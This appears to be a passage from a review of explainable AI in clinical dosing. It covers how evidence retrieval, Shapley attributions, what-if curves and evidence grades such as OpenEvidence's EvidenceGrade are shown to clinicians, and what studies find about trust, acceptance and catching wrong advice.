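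The remedy is to keep documents outside the model, where a developer can replace them. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* points out that guideline updates can then take effect immediately, without retraining. The developer should remove the old version from the search but archive it, so that an investigator can later see what the tool read. Replacing the label doesn't remove the old dose from the model's parameters, though. Years of web pages mention the higher doses of citalopram, and the editing test would show whether the model still relies on those doses.

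The evidence may come from the wrong population. In mid-2025, Benjamin and colleagues had 11 clinicians in six countries ask OpenEvidence standard questions about ten common conditions. Each question included the clinician's institution and country. The clinicians rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, though this figure is rough because they were also the researchers and gave only 80 ratings. Most of the references came from the United States, and none came from the Global South. For a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool failed to list malaria as a possible cause.

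The clinicians had told the tool where they were, but including the patient's circumstances in the question isn't enough if the collection has no suitable documents, or if the search doesn't use the country to rank them. Developers can add local guidelines and store the population with each document, so that the software can filter by country, age or kidney function before the model writes anything. Alu and Oluwadare also propose that curators flag studies with large demographic gaps, so that the tool can show a warning next to the recommendation.

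The software may have retrieved only a paper's abstract. Many collections contain mostly abstracts because full papers often aren't free. An abstract usually gives the average result and the main dose, but the list of excluded patients and the dose adjustments for weak kidneys are more likely to be in the full text. If a trial excluded everyone with a clearance below 30 mL/min, an abstract that omits this can make the trial's dose look suitable for a woman with a clearance of 27.

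Access to full text solves most of this. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that OpenEvidence has partnerships with Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, a US network of cancer centres that writes guidelines, and the publishers of leading journals such as JAMA. Agreements like these can let a tool use more than the abstract. If a developer has no such agreement, the citation should say "abstract only". This label is easy to add and lets the clinician see what still needs checking, although a clinician without a subscription may be unable to check it.

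Finally, a tool may present a weak study as strong. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested whether GPT and Gemini could draft updates to guidelines for a rare lymphoma. Both overstated the evidence and often called modest effects "practice-changing". Gemini tended to present results from early-phase trials, which are small and mainly test safety and dose, as the standard of care. GPT made 62 errors, including 12 invented studies, and Gemini made 36. Checking that each source exists would catch the invented studies but not the overstated early-phase results, because real trials had reported them.

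The usual remedy is to grade the strength of the evidence. GRADE, a widely used system, rates certainty from high to very low based on study design, consistency and other factors. Alu and Oluwadare propose storing a GRADE rating with each source, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenEvidence already labels the strength of its evidence.

Ahmed and colleagues label each fact in their graph Gold, Silver or Bronze and translate these labels into high, moderate and low certainty in GRADE, but the labels depend on agreement between sources or models. A fact is Gold if a curated reference and the research literature both contain it, Silver if several documents contain it or several models extracted it, and Bronze if one model extracted it from one source. A result from a single large randomised trial could therefore appear as low certainty, while a claim that several weak papers repeat could appear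 as moderate. About 89% of the facts the system retrieved were Bronze.

Even a proper grade applies to a particular claim, not a whole paper. A large trial of enoxaparin can be strong evidence that 1 mg/kg every 12 hours treats clots in people with healthy kidneys. If the trial enrolled almost nobody with a clearance below 30 mL/min, it is weak evidence about the woman's dose, and the label next to the link should show that.

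## How the reasons and sources are shown to clinicians

A pharmacist may look at a dosing screen for less than a minute before approving an infusion, so a developer has to choose which reasons and sources to include in the rationale display, the part of the screen that shows them. Six kinds of rationale display are common, and they suit different questions.

| Display | What a clinician can learn from it | What it leaves out |
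|---|---|---|
| Predicted concentration curve | Whether the dose should reach the target | Whether the inputs are right |
| Feature attribution | Which inputs moved the output away from a baseline | Whether those inputs are current |
| What-if curve | How the output would change if one input were different | Whether that change is realistic |
| Similar past patients | What happened to people like this one | Whether the treatment was the cause |
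| Matched guideline criteria | Which rule applies, and which of the patient's values met it | Whether the rule suits this patient |
| Quoted passage with an evidence grade | What the source says and how strong the research is | Whether the search missed something better |

### The predicted curve

Dosing software usually plots the drug's concentration over the next few days as a line that rises with each infusion and falls until the next. Measured levels appear as dots. If the dots are far from the line, the pharmacist knows something is wrong with the model, the recorded times or the patient's kidneys.

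A prediction drawn as a single line looks more certain than it is. In the earlier vancomycin calculation, 1,350 mg a day gave a predicted exposure of 500 mg·h/L before anyone had measured a level. Given the variation between patients assumed there, 95% of people with the same characteristics would have an exposure between 278 and 900, and only about half would be within the target of 400 to 600. Software can shade this range around the line, which shows the pharmacist why an early blood level is useful. But the shading covers only ordinary differences between patients, so a three-week-old creatinine result can put both the line and the shading in the wrong place.

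### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives the formula for the contribution of input $i$:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

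$M$ is the full set of $m$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the software's expected output given only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in that expected output when $i$ is added. This change depends on which inputs are already in $S$, so the formula averages it over every order in which the inputs could be added.

In an invented example, a model uses kidney function and weight to recommend a daily dose for a heavy man with weak kidneys. Without either input, the model recommends the baseline dose of 1,000 mg. It recommends 800 mg with his kidney function alone, 1,300 mg with his weight alone, and 1,000 mg with both.

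| Order in which the model learns the inputs | Change due to kidney function | Change due to weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function first | 800 − 1,000 = −200 | 1,000 − 800 = +200 |
| Weight first | 1,000 − 1,300 = −300 | 1,300 − 1,000 = +300 |
| Average | −250 | +250 |

The screen would show two bars of equal length pointing in opposite directions. This is useful because 1,000 mg looks like an ordinary dose, and the bars show that it results from two large effects that cancel out. If someone entered the patient's weight wrongly and it is actually average, he should get 800 mg.

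But the bars show only how the model used the numbers it received, so they can't reveal that the weight is wrong. They would also look the same if the creatinine were three weeks old and his kidney function had since declined, or if the dosing equation came from patients very different from him.

They are also easy to misread. Kidney function contributes −250 mg, so a doctor might conclude that the patient would need 1,250 mg if his kidneys were normal. The model's recommendation would be 1,300 mg, because −250 mg is an average over two orders and normal kidneys correspond to only one of them.

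The contributions depend on the baseline too. Suppose a kidney ward uses its own typical patient as the baseline, someone of average weight whose kidneys are worse than this man's. The model recommends 600 mg for that patient, and would recommend 750 mg if the patient had this man's weight. His kidney function now contributes +225 mg and his weight +175 mg. The bar for his kidneys has switched direction, although he and his dose are the same as before.

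This happens with real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment with a related method, in which changing the baseline from zero to the average reversed the sign for most inputs. The paper doesn't count this as a failure, since different baselines correspond to different questions, but it says researchers should state which baseline they used. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data, which includes most patient records, rarely has a neutral reference point. A line such as "compared with the average patient on this ward" would fit under the bars and should be included.

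Inputs that rise and fall together cause another problem. Urea, a waste product, tends to build up along with creatinine. Suppose the two moved in perfect step, the model used only creatinine, and a high creatinine result cut the dose from 1,000 to 800 mg. One version of the method fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, and attributes the whole 200 mg reduction to creatinine. Another fills them in with values that fit the known ones, and attributes 100 mg to each input, so a pharmacist would think the urea result had affected the dose. The first version is better for tracing the dose here, because the model never used urea. However, it may test the model on patients who couldn't exist, whose kidneys are failing by one measure and healthy by the other.

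An attribution can be correct about the model without identifying a medical cause. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, quote a clinician whose project found that a hormone level was significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician considered it "complete nonsense" because the hormone was only a sign of a drug that very sick patients were taking. A bar chart could rank that hormone first and still describe the model accurately. In a simulated diabetes example, *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a variable whose high values appear to lower the risk, and argues that attributions need causal context.

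### What-if curves and similar patients

The software draws a what-if curve by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and recalculating the output each time. *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (2023) describes a dashboard with such curves for a model that predicts risk in patients with gut bleeding. The dashboard also offers curves averaged over many patients, which are less useful for treating one person. If raising an input increases the risk for half of patients and lowers it equally for the rest, the average curve is flat.

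What-if curves are probably the most practical display for a clinician who doubts an input. If a creatinine result is old, the pharmacist can use the curve to look up the dose at the values a new test might plausibly show. If the curve is flat across those values, the test can wait. In the vancomycin example, the curve is steep because doubling the creatinine halves the dose. The curves are less reliable far from the patient's real values, because kidney failure changes many inputs at once and the software varies only one.

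The GutGPT dashboard also finds similar patients. Its model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions until they reach an end point, or leaf. The similarity between two patients is the share of trees that send them to the same leaf, so if 70 out of 100 trees do, it is 70%. Because this measure reflects only the distinctions the model makes, it may differ from a doctor's judgment of which patients are alike.

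### Seven doctors and a dashboard for piperacillin

*Towards Trustful Machine Learning for Antimicrobial Therapy* (2025), a paper from Ghent University, describes a dashboard that combines several of these displays. The underlying model uses nine inputs to predict the blood concentration of piperacillin, an antibiotic common in intensive care. The dashboard always showed the last dose, the predicted concentration on a scale with the therapeutic range, and the patient's values. Doctors could open three more panels, which showed Shapley values, what-if curves, and similar patients from the training data.

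Six intensive care doctors and a clinical microbiologist worked through five cases based on real patients, without instructions on how to use the dashboard. They then scored how much each part of the dashboard helped to explain the model.

| Part of the dashboard | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted concentration | 8.1 |
| Last dose given | 8.1 |
| Margin between therapeutic and toxic levels | 7.6 |
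| What-if curves | 7.0 |
| Patient's values | 6.3 |
| Shapley values | 5.4 |
| Similar patients | 5.4 |

The three parts that scored highest don't explain the model. Only seven doctors from one hospital rated the parts, so the exact order means little, and what the doctors understood is more informative. All seven described the what-if curves correctly, but several couldn't work out what the Shapley panel showed, and its scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

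Training might help, but perhaps not much. *Towards Trustful Machine Learning for Antimicrobial Therapy* cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which few data scientists could accurately describe this kind of chart. How a developer draws the values also seems to matter. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, 206 clinicians compared three ways of drawing several hours of Shapley values for patients who might need a breathing tube. They rated a heatmap, which uses coloured cells, most useful.

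The doctors in Ghent liked seeing similar patients but couldn't tell whether the model had learned from these patients or had only made predictions for them. A caption would have answered this question about provenance. Even then, the panel would have been an imperfect trace because, as the researchers acknowledge, it is hard to confirm that the patients their method picks are the most influential.

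Two of the five predictions were badly wrong. One was 216 mg/L, above the therapeutic range, when the laboratory had measured 119, which was within it. The other was 68, below the range, when the measured value was 109. None of the doctors suggested that either prediction might be flawed. The researchers hadn't asked them to look for errors, so this is weak evidence about how carefully they would check a real patient's dose. It does show that people can rate a display well while missing an error that would lead them to change a good dose.

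### Guideline criteria, quoted passages and grades

A recommendation that follows a rule is clearest when shown as a checklist of the rule's conditions with the patient's values next to them. The checklist for the woman who needs enoxaparin might read "creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min: yes, 27, from today's sample" and "on dialysis: not recorded". Software that treats a missing entry as "no" should show this, because the doctor can usually find out the answer by asking the patient.

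When the source is a document, the display can quote the passage that contains the dose, so a clinician can check in a few seconds whether it supports the recommendation. For some tools, this is now a bigger concern than whether the source exists. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't examine whether the references supported the answers.

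A quotation from a weak study looks just like one from a strong study. In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature meant to address this problem by grading the published evidence behind every answer. It builds on the GRADE system.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* explains the steps. The software first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores each retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model weighs the strength of the study designs, how well the results agree, how precise they are and how directly they apply to the question. The answer gets one letter:

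| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews or guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples or indirect outcomes |
| C | Weaker designs, such as expert opinion, or stronger ones with several serious limitations |
| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from how a drug acts |
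| U | The software could not assign a grade |

A single letter grade for a whole dosing answer is quick to read, but it could hide the grade for the dose, which the doctor needs. An answer usually contains several claims, and the reduced dose of enoxaparin may rest on weaker evidence than the usual dose. Many dose reductions for poor kidney function come from studies that measured drug levels rather than clots or bleeds. Drug levels are an indirect outcome, so such a dose might deserve only a B even where it is standard practice.

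iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from a competitor, makes a similar point about mixed claims. In the full GRADE process, an expert panel assesses each important outcome separately, often over weeks or months. The post also lists difficulties that it says OpenEvidence itself admits. An automatic search can miss studies, especially negative ones. Several papers about the same patients can look like independent confirmation, and a pooled analysis may include trials that the answer also cites separately. iatroX has a commercial interest in these criticisms, but they follow from how the feature works and are hard to dispute.

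OpenEvidence describes EvidenceGrade as a "starting point" and a complement to formal reviews, which seems fair. It is useful for the many questions that no panel has assessed. No independent test of the grades appears to have been published by December 2026. A second post from iatroX, *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, proposes having reviewers trained in GRADE assess the same questions. That would be the right comparison as long as at least two reviewers grade each question, because interpreting the software's disagreements with experts requires knowing how often the experts disagree with each other.

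### What clinicians ask for

Two interview studies from 2025 asked clinicians what they would want to see. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the West Midlands of England: 13 general practitioners (two still in training), three nurse practitioners, two pharmacists and two geriatricians. Most of them discussed an invented patient, Janet, who has several long-term conditions and needs an antidepressant that won't make them worse or interact with her other drugs.

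Nine of the 20 participants would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained the rationale, especially for an unfamiliar suggestion. One general practitioner wanted to see Janet's risk of bleeding on aspirin and the antidepressant sertraline weighed against the weight gain or higher blood pressure that another drug might cause. None of the Shapley charts described above would provide this comparison of treatments. Eleven participants wanted output that patients could understand too, and 16 insisted on a simple interface that works with the existing record system. Six worried about the quality of the coded entries in patients' records, the data a recommendation would depend on.

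Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland (13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists) about implants and other devices that read brain signals and automatically adjust electrical stimulation. The "dose" in these devices is an electrical current rather than a drug. Only three of the 20 brought up formal explanation methods, such as feature attribution or what-if examples, without prompting. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm.

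The clinicians were more interested in the data. Nine wanted charts or statistics describing the patients the model learned from, to judge whether their own patients were similar. Four doubted that training data could capture the full range of symptoms. One wanted links to the papers behind the model's decisions. Three wanted access to the raw data, but all three also did research.

The counts may understate what clinicians want, because people in an open interview don't always mention everything they want. The samples also have gaps, since nobody in the British study gave an age of 55 or over, and 18 of the 20 participants in the other study were men. Most of the British participants had little or no experience of AI in healthcare, and their interviewer belonged to the project developing the tool they were discussing. Still, both groups cared more about whether a recommendation made sense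 for their patient than about how the algorithm worked, and the highest scores from the seven doctors in Ghent reflected the same preference.

### Too much information

Each display above has some use, but a screen with all six would be nearly unusable. One trainee in the study by Cooper and colleagues liked the idea of comparing antidepressants by their effects on Janet's diabetes, blood pressure and depression, but feared it might overwhelm her. Staff also have limited time. If a pharmacist approves 60 orders in a morning, thirty extra seconds on each adds half an hour.

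Schopp and colleagues report that their participants wanted "practical intelligibility", meaning enough information to use a system safely without needless complexity. They suggest tiered explanations, with different material for clinicians, regulators and patients. Developers can also layer the detail shown to a single user. The Ghent dashboard, for example, kept its three explanation panels closed until a doctor opened them, and its designers stopped at three methods to avoid overwhelming people.

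For a vancomycin dose, the first layer could show the dose, the predicted exposure, the name of the model, and the creatinine with its collection time. One click could open the concentration curve, the what-if curve for creatinine, each drug level with its date, and a short description of the patients whose data were used to build the model. The full calculation and the log could be in a layer below that, for the rare case when someone has to reconstruct the dose.

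When information is shown in layers, busy clinicians often won't open the second one. Developers should therefore sort it by whether it could change the decision rather than by how technical it is. The collection time of a blood sample usually matters little and should go in small type beside the result. But if the sample is three weeks old, the software should show its age at the top of the screen, above the dose.

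## Whether seeing reasons and sources changes trust and acceptance

The doctors in Ghent liked much of the piperacillin dashboard, but none of them questioned the two badly wrong predictions on it. Researchers have to measure separately whether doctors like a display, follow its advice and are right to follow it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate it on a scale. Acceptance is behaviour, such as prescribing the dose the tool recommends. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires knowing which doses were right.

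### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a tool recommends 100 doses, 90 right and 10 wrong. Clinicians accept 80% of the right doses and 60% of the wrong ones. After the developer adds a panel showing the tool's reasons and sources, they accept 92% of the right doses and 75% of the wrong ones.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right doses accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 82.8 |
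| Wrong doses accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 7.5 |
| All doses accepted | 78 | 90.3 |

Harmful acceptances have risen from 6 to 7.5. A survey would probably still find that trust had risen, and the panel would seem successful if judged by the total number of accepted doses.

The panel might still be worth having, because clinicians now accept 10.8 more right doses. It does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong dose is more than 7.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one (10.8 ÷ 1.5). That is quite possible for vancomycin, because a pharmacist who rejects a good recommendation will usually choose another reasonable dose, whereas a dose that is far too high can injure the patient's kidneys.

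### Pharmacists and a vancomycin tool

Clinicians' stated opinions of a tool can be an unreliable predictor of whether they will follow it. Liu, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, interviewed 13 pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in spring 2020 about an AI tool for vancomycin. Nine (69%) agreed that it could improve their dosing decisions and said they would use it.

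Each pharmacist then chose doses for eight intensive care cases, and saw the tool's dose only after giving their own. The two doses differed in 88 of the 104 decisions. The pharmacists kept their own dose in 69 of these (78%) and changed it in 19, mainly when the tool's dose was close to theirs.

Some of the pharmacists blamed the lack of reasons. One said they wouldn't change a dose without knowing which factors the AI had used to classify it as too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues asked what would make the pharmacists more likely to follow the tool, they requested a rationale for each dose. They also wanted to see the half-life and the peak, trough and total exposure the tool predicted for its dose and for theirs.

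This doesn't show that reasons would have changed their minds, because the study didn't test a version of the tool that gave them. Other pharmacists were sure of their own dose, and one said that no computer could have convinced them otherwise. Committing to a dose before seeing the tool's may also have made pharmacists more inclined to defend their own. The study had no independent standard for which dose was better, so they may have been right to defend it.

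### Four kinds of help for intensive care doctors

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give the same advice with and without one. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), with 86 intensive care doctors and the AI Clinician, the system that learned doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis from past patients. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, the first four as practice. The other twelve covered four experimental conditions, in which the doctor saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions: a chart of what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

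The table gives the average change in dose for the same patients, compared with doctors who saw only the data.

| Information added | Change in fluids (mL/hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice clearly changed what doctors prescribed, while the effect of seeing other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation did not make the advice more influential. Doctors took about 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so few of them can have studied the explanation for long. The prescribing averages count changes in either direction, and nobody knew the best dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the advice improved their treatment.

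Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, which is a good reason to be wary of any study that only asks clinicians whether explanations help them.

The explanation was weak, though. The screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group that the AI Clinician had chosen. This partly explains why it chose that group, but not why patients in the group should get that dose. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. Their 2023 result applies to one basic kind of explanation, so a better one might have more effect.

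Doctors seem more willing to adjust fluids and vasopressors than the pharmacists were to adjust vancomycin. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that physicians in a physical simulation changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing an AI's suggestion. The pharmacists changed theirs in 19 of 104 decisions (18%). One possible reason is that a doctor can reverse a change in fluids an hour later. Some of the suggestions in the simulation were deliberately unsafe, so a higher rate of change was not necessarily better.

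### Negotiating with the advice

Treatment advice often has several parts, and a clinician can follow some and not others. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, another early study of the AI Clinician, which they rebuilt using the records of 18,143 patients. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI and saw a plain-text recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of Shapley values, and for the fourth, a chart ranking five possible treatments.

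Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the Shapley chart than with text alone, and said the chart gave them more confidence. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either version. They chose that treatment 33% of the time when they saw no recommendation, so most of the agreement would have happened without the AI. The charts always came after the plain text, so some of the higher ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

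Sivaraman and colleagues had picked patients for whom the AI disagreed with common practice, which probably lowered agreement. But the average also hid very different habits:

| What the clinician did | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Ignored the AI in every decision | 7 |
| Negotiated, taking some parts of the advice and changing or delaying others | 12 |
| Considered each recommendation, then took all of it or none | 3 |
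| Relied on the AI for at least part of every decision | 2 |

One of the negotiators agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours. These clinicians used the charts to question proposed treatments. One rejected a recommendation because the Shapley chart listed a low urea result and the clinician couldn't see why that would favour fluids over vasopressors. Another dropped a plan to restart vasopressors because the chart of treatments showed that few clinicians had done so.

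Negotiation can produce a treatment that nobody recommended, although it is often sensible. In 36 of the decisions made with AI, the clinician departed from what most senior physicians in the study had chosen without it. Only six of those decisions matched the AI completely. The AI had estimated the value of fluids and vasopressors as a pair, so its estimate doesn't apply when a clinician takes the fluids from one pair and the vasopressors from another. Some of the vancomycin pharmacists said they would "split the difference" between the tool's dose and their own, which is less risky because the result lies between two considered doses.

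### Confidence can rise faster than accuracy

More recent studies have compared clinicians' decisions with a reference answer. In He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. They chose first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and an explanation listing the ten most important factors. Three specialists set the reference doses.

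| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's dose and explanation than when they had no AI. Adding the explanation improved accuracy over the dose alone, but by too little to rule out chance. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Junior clinicians became more accurate, while senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy hardly changed. The senior clinicians' result is worrying because a confident doctor has less reason to check.

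In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanation with a scrambled one that contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit of the AI's help then shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This shows that the clinicians were reading the explanations, but the amount of harm is harder to judge because the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence. A doctor who rightly became less confident after reading a scrambled explanation would also have scored lower.

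The explanations may not show how the model reached its recommendations. A panel of doctors reviewed early versions, and the developers added constraints until the explanations agreed with accepted medical knowledge. For one patient, the original explanation showed a smaller insulin dose and a higher glucose result together lowering the recommendation. The doctors considered this wrong, and with the constraint added, the explanation showed the combination raising it. The constraint didn't change the model, so if the model had made that mistake, the corrected explanation would hide it from the clinician.

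In a second 2026 experiment, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested AICare, a copilot that predicts risks but does not recommend doses. The participants were 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. AICare estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or the risk of premature birth for a woman carrying more than one baby. Its screen shows how the risk has changed over time, which measurements contributed most, and a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five without it.

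Clinicians reported significantly more confidence and less mental effort with the copilot. Accuracy did not change significantly, though Zhu and colleagues could compare it only for the eight clinicians at one hospital. The reported percentages work out to 25 correct assessments out of 40 without the copilot and 29 with it. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the three junior ones fell from 11 to 9 out of 15.

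Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but screen recordings suggest a possible cause. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for juniors, and switched more often between old and current data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the senior clinicians were testing the AI's logic, while the juniors used its summary to organise their own analysis. Only three juniors appeared in the recordings, and juniors gained most in the insulin study, so it is too early to say which group benefits more from a detailed display.

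### Which information changes a plan

A display can affect clinicians' thinking in many ways that a count of accepted recommendations misses. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how separate pieces of information affected that thinking. They followed six intensive care teams on rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients. Different screens combined eight kinds of cue, including a risk score, the patient's unusual features, and how often past doctors had chosen a treatment for similar patients. They identified eleven patterns of influence, including considering an alternative, second-guessing a plan and resolving a contradiction.

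An AI suggestion can change treatment without giving reasons, simply by reminding a doctor that an option exists. For one man, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of those did. Only one of the six who saw no AI considered them.

Reasons had the most effect when they pointed to something unexpected. One woman's screen flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan had shown no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence, decided that her heart could cope, and were willing to give more fluids, although the AI would have suggested the opposite. A study that measured only acceptance would count this as a failure, even though the display had prompted the physicians to check the evidence,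 as its designers would want.

By contrast, a list of the features that the patient shared with similar patients had no visible influence on anyone. The explanation in the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues was almost the same, listing the measurements on which the patient was most typical. It added nothing, perhaps because doctors already know what a typical sepsis patient looks like, and learning that this patient is typical gives them no reason to change a dose.

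Only five or six physicians saw each screen for each patient, so the individual counts are rough. But the pattern suggests that a dosing screen can leave out a list of ordinary results that the pharmacist expected.

### What reviews of the research find

Reviews report that explanations usually, but not always, raise trust. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) searched the literature in March 2023 and found ten studies that measured the effect on practising clinicians. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and varied with the type or quality of the explanation in two. This tally is crude because it gives a survey of 295 physicians the same weight as an evaluation by two. All ten studies also had at least a moderate risk of bias.

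The two studies with varied results, both by Naiseh and colleagues, are the most relevant to dosing because they were about cancer drugs. In one, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify the incorrect ones, which is the same problem as in the example of 100 recommendations. In the other, some participants skipped the explanations, misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

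*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers a larger body of work on scans and other images. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. These results are more encouraging, and the right diagnosis is often known in imaging studies. But some of the improvement may come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors had AI help that included explanations, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanations. Doctors can also check a highlighted area of a scan by looking at it, but they can't check a recommended dose that way.

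Most of the experiments on treatment lasted about an hour or less, so they measured first impressions. Clinicians in three interview studies from 2026 described trust as something that takes longer:

- In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians who treat HIV wanted to know why a tool had flagged a patient as high risk, but they expected to compare its judgment with their own over a period of parallel use before trusting it.
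- The heart specialists and other professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* all thought explanations made a tool more valuable. They also wanted training, concrete cases and a record of consistent performance.
- *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, from Australian critical care, distinguishes a clinician's initial trust from trust over time. Explanations can support the first by making a tool seem useful, and the second as clinicians learn how useful it is in practice.

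Dosing software has an advantage because pharmacists can compare each of its predictions with the measured drug level. After fifty patients, a pharmacist should have learned more about how far to trust the software from those comparisons than from any explanation on the screen.

### Citations and trust

A citation can increase trust even if nobody opens it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people recruited through the website Prolific, from the general public rather than from clinicians. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, while others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions.

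Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, so developers shouldn't expect a long list of references to make a recommended dose more convincing.

Random and valid citations looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the other answers, they were responding to little more than the presence of a number. Random citations lost their advantage when participants checked them. Those answers had an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

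Trust was lower overall when people checked an answer's source. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to check, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look at its source. Checking doubtful answers would be a healthy habit in a pharmacist, and a developer who saw more checking and lower trust ratings after adding citations would be wrong to treat that as a failure.

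The chatbot wrote its answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for pages that matched it. Even the valid citations could therefore help readers check an answer but not show where it came from. There is no sign that participants noticed this.

Another experiment from 2025 suggests that sources and explanations have different effects. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on the model when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, but relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. These participants were also not clinicians making treatment decisions.

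Clinicians have more training than the participants in the study by Ding and colleagues and more reason to check sources, but often less time. If they checked as rarely as those participants did, and chose at random, they would check the sources for about ten of the 100 recommendations, including about one of the ten wrong doses.

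## Whether seeing reasons and sources helps clinicians catch wrong advice

A pharmacist who opens a source still has to notice that the recommended dose is wrong, which can be harder after seeing the software's answer. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, such as giving vancomycin at a dose the software calculated from a three-week-old creatinine. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, a pharmacist used to drug-interaction alerts may approve a dangerous combination because no alert appeared.

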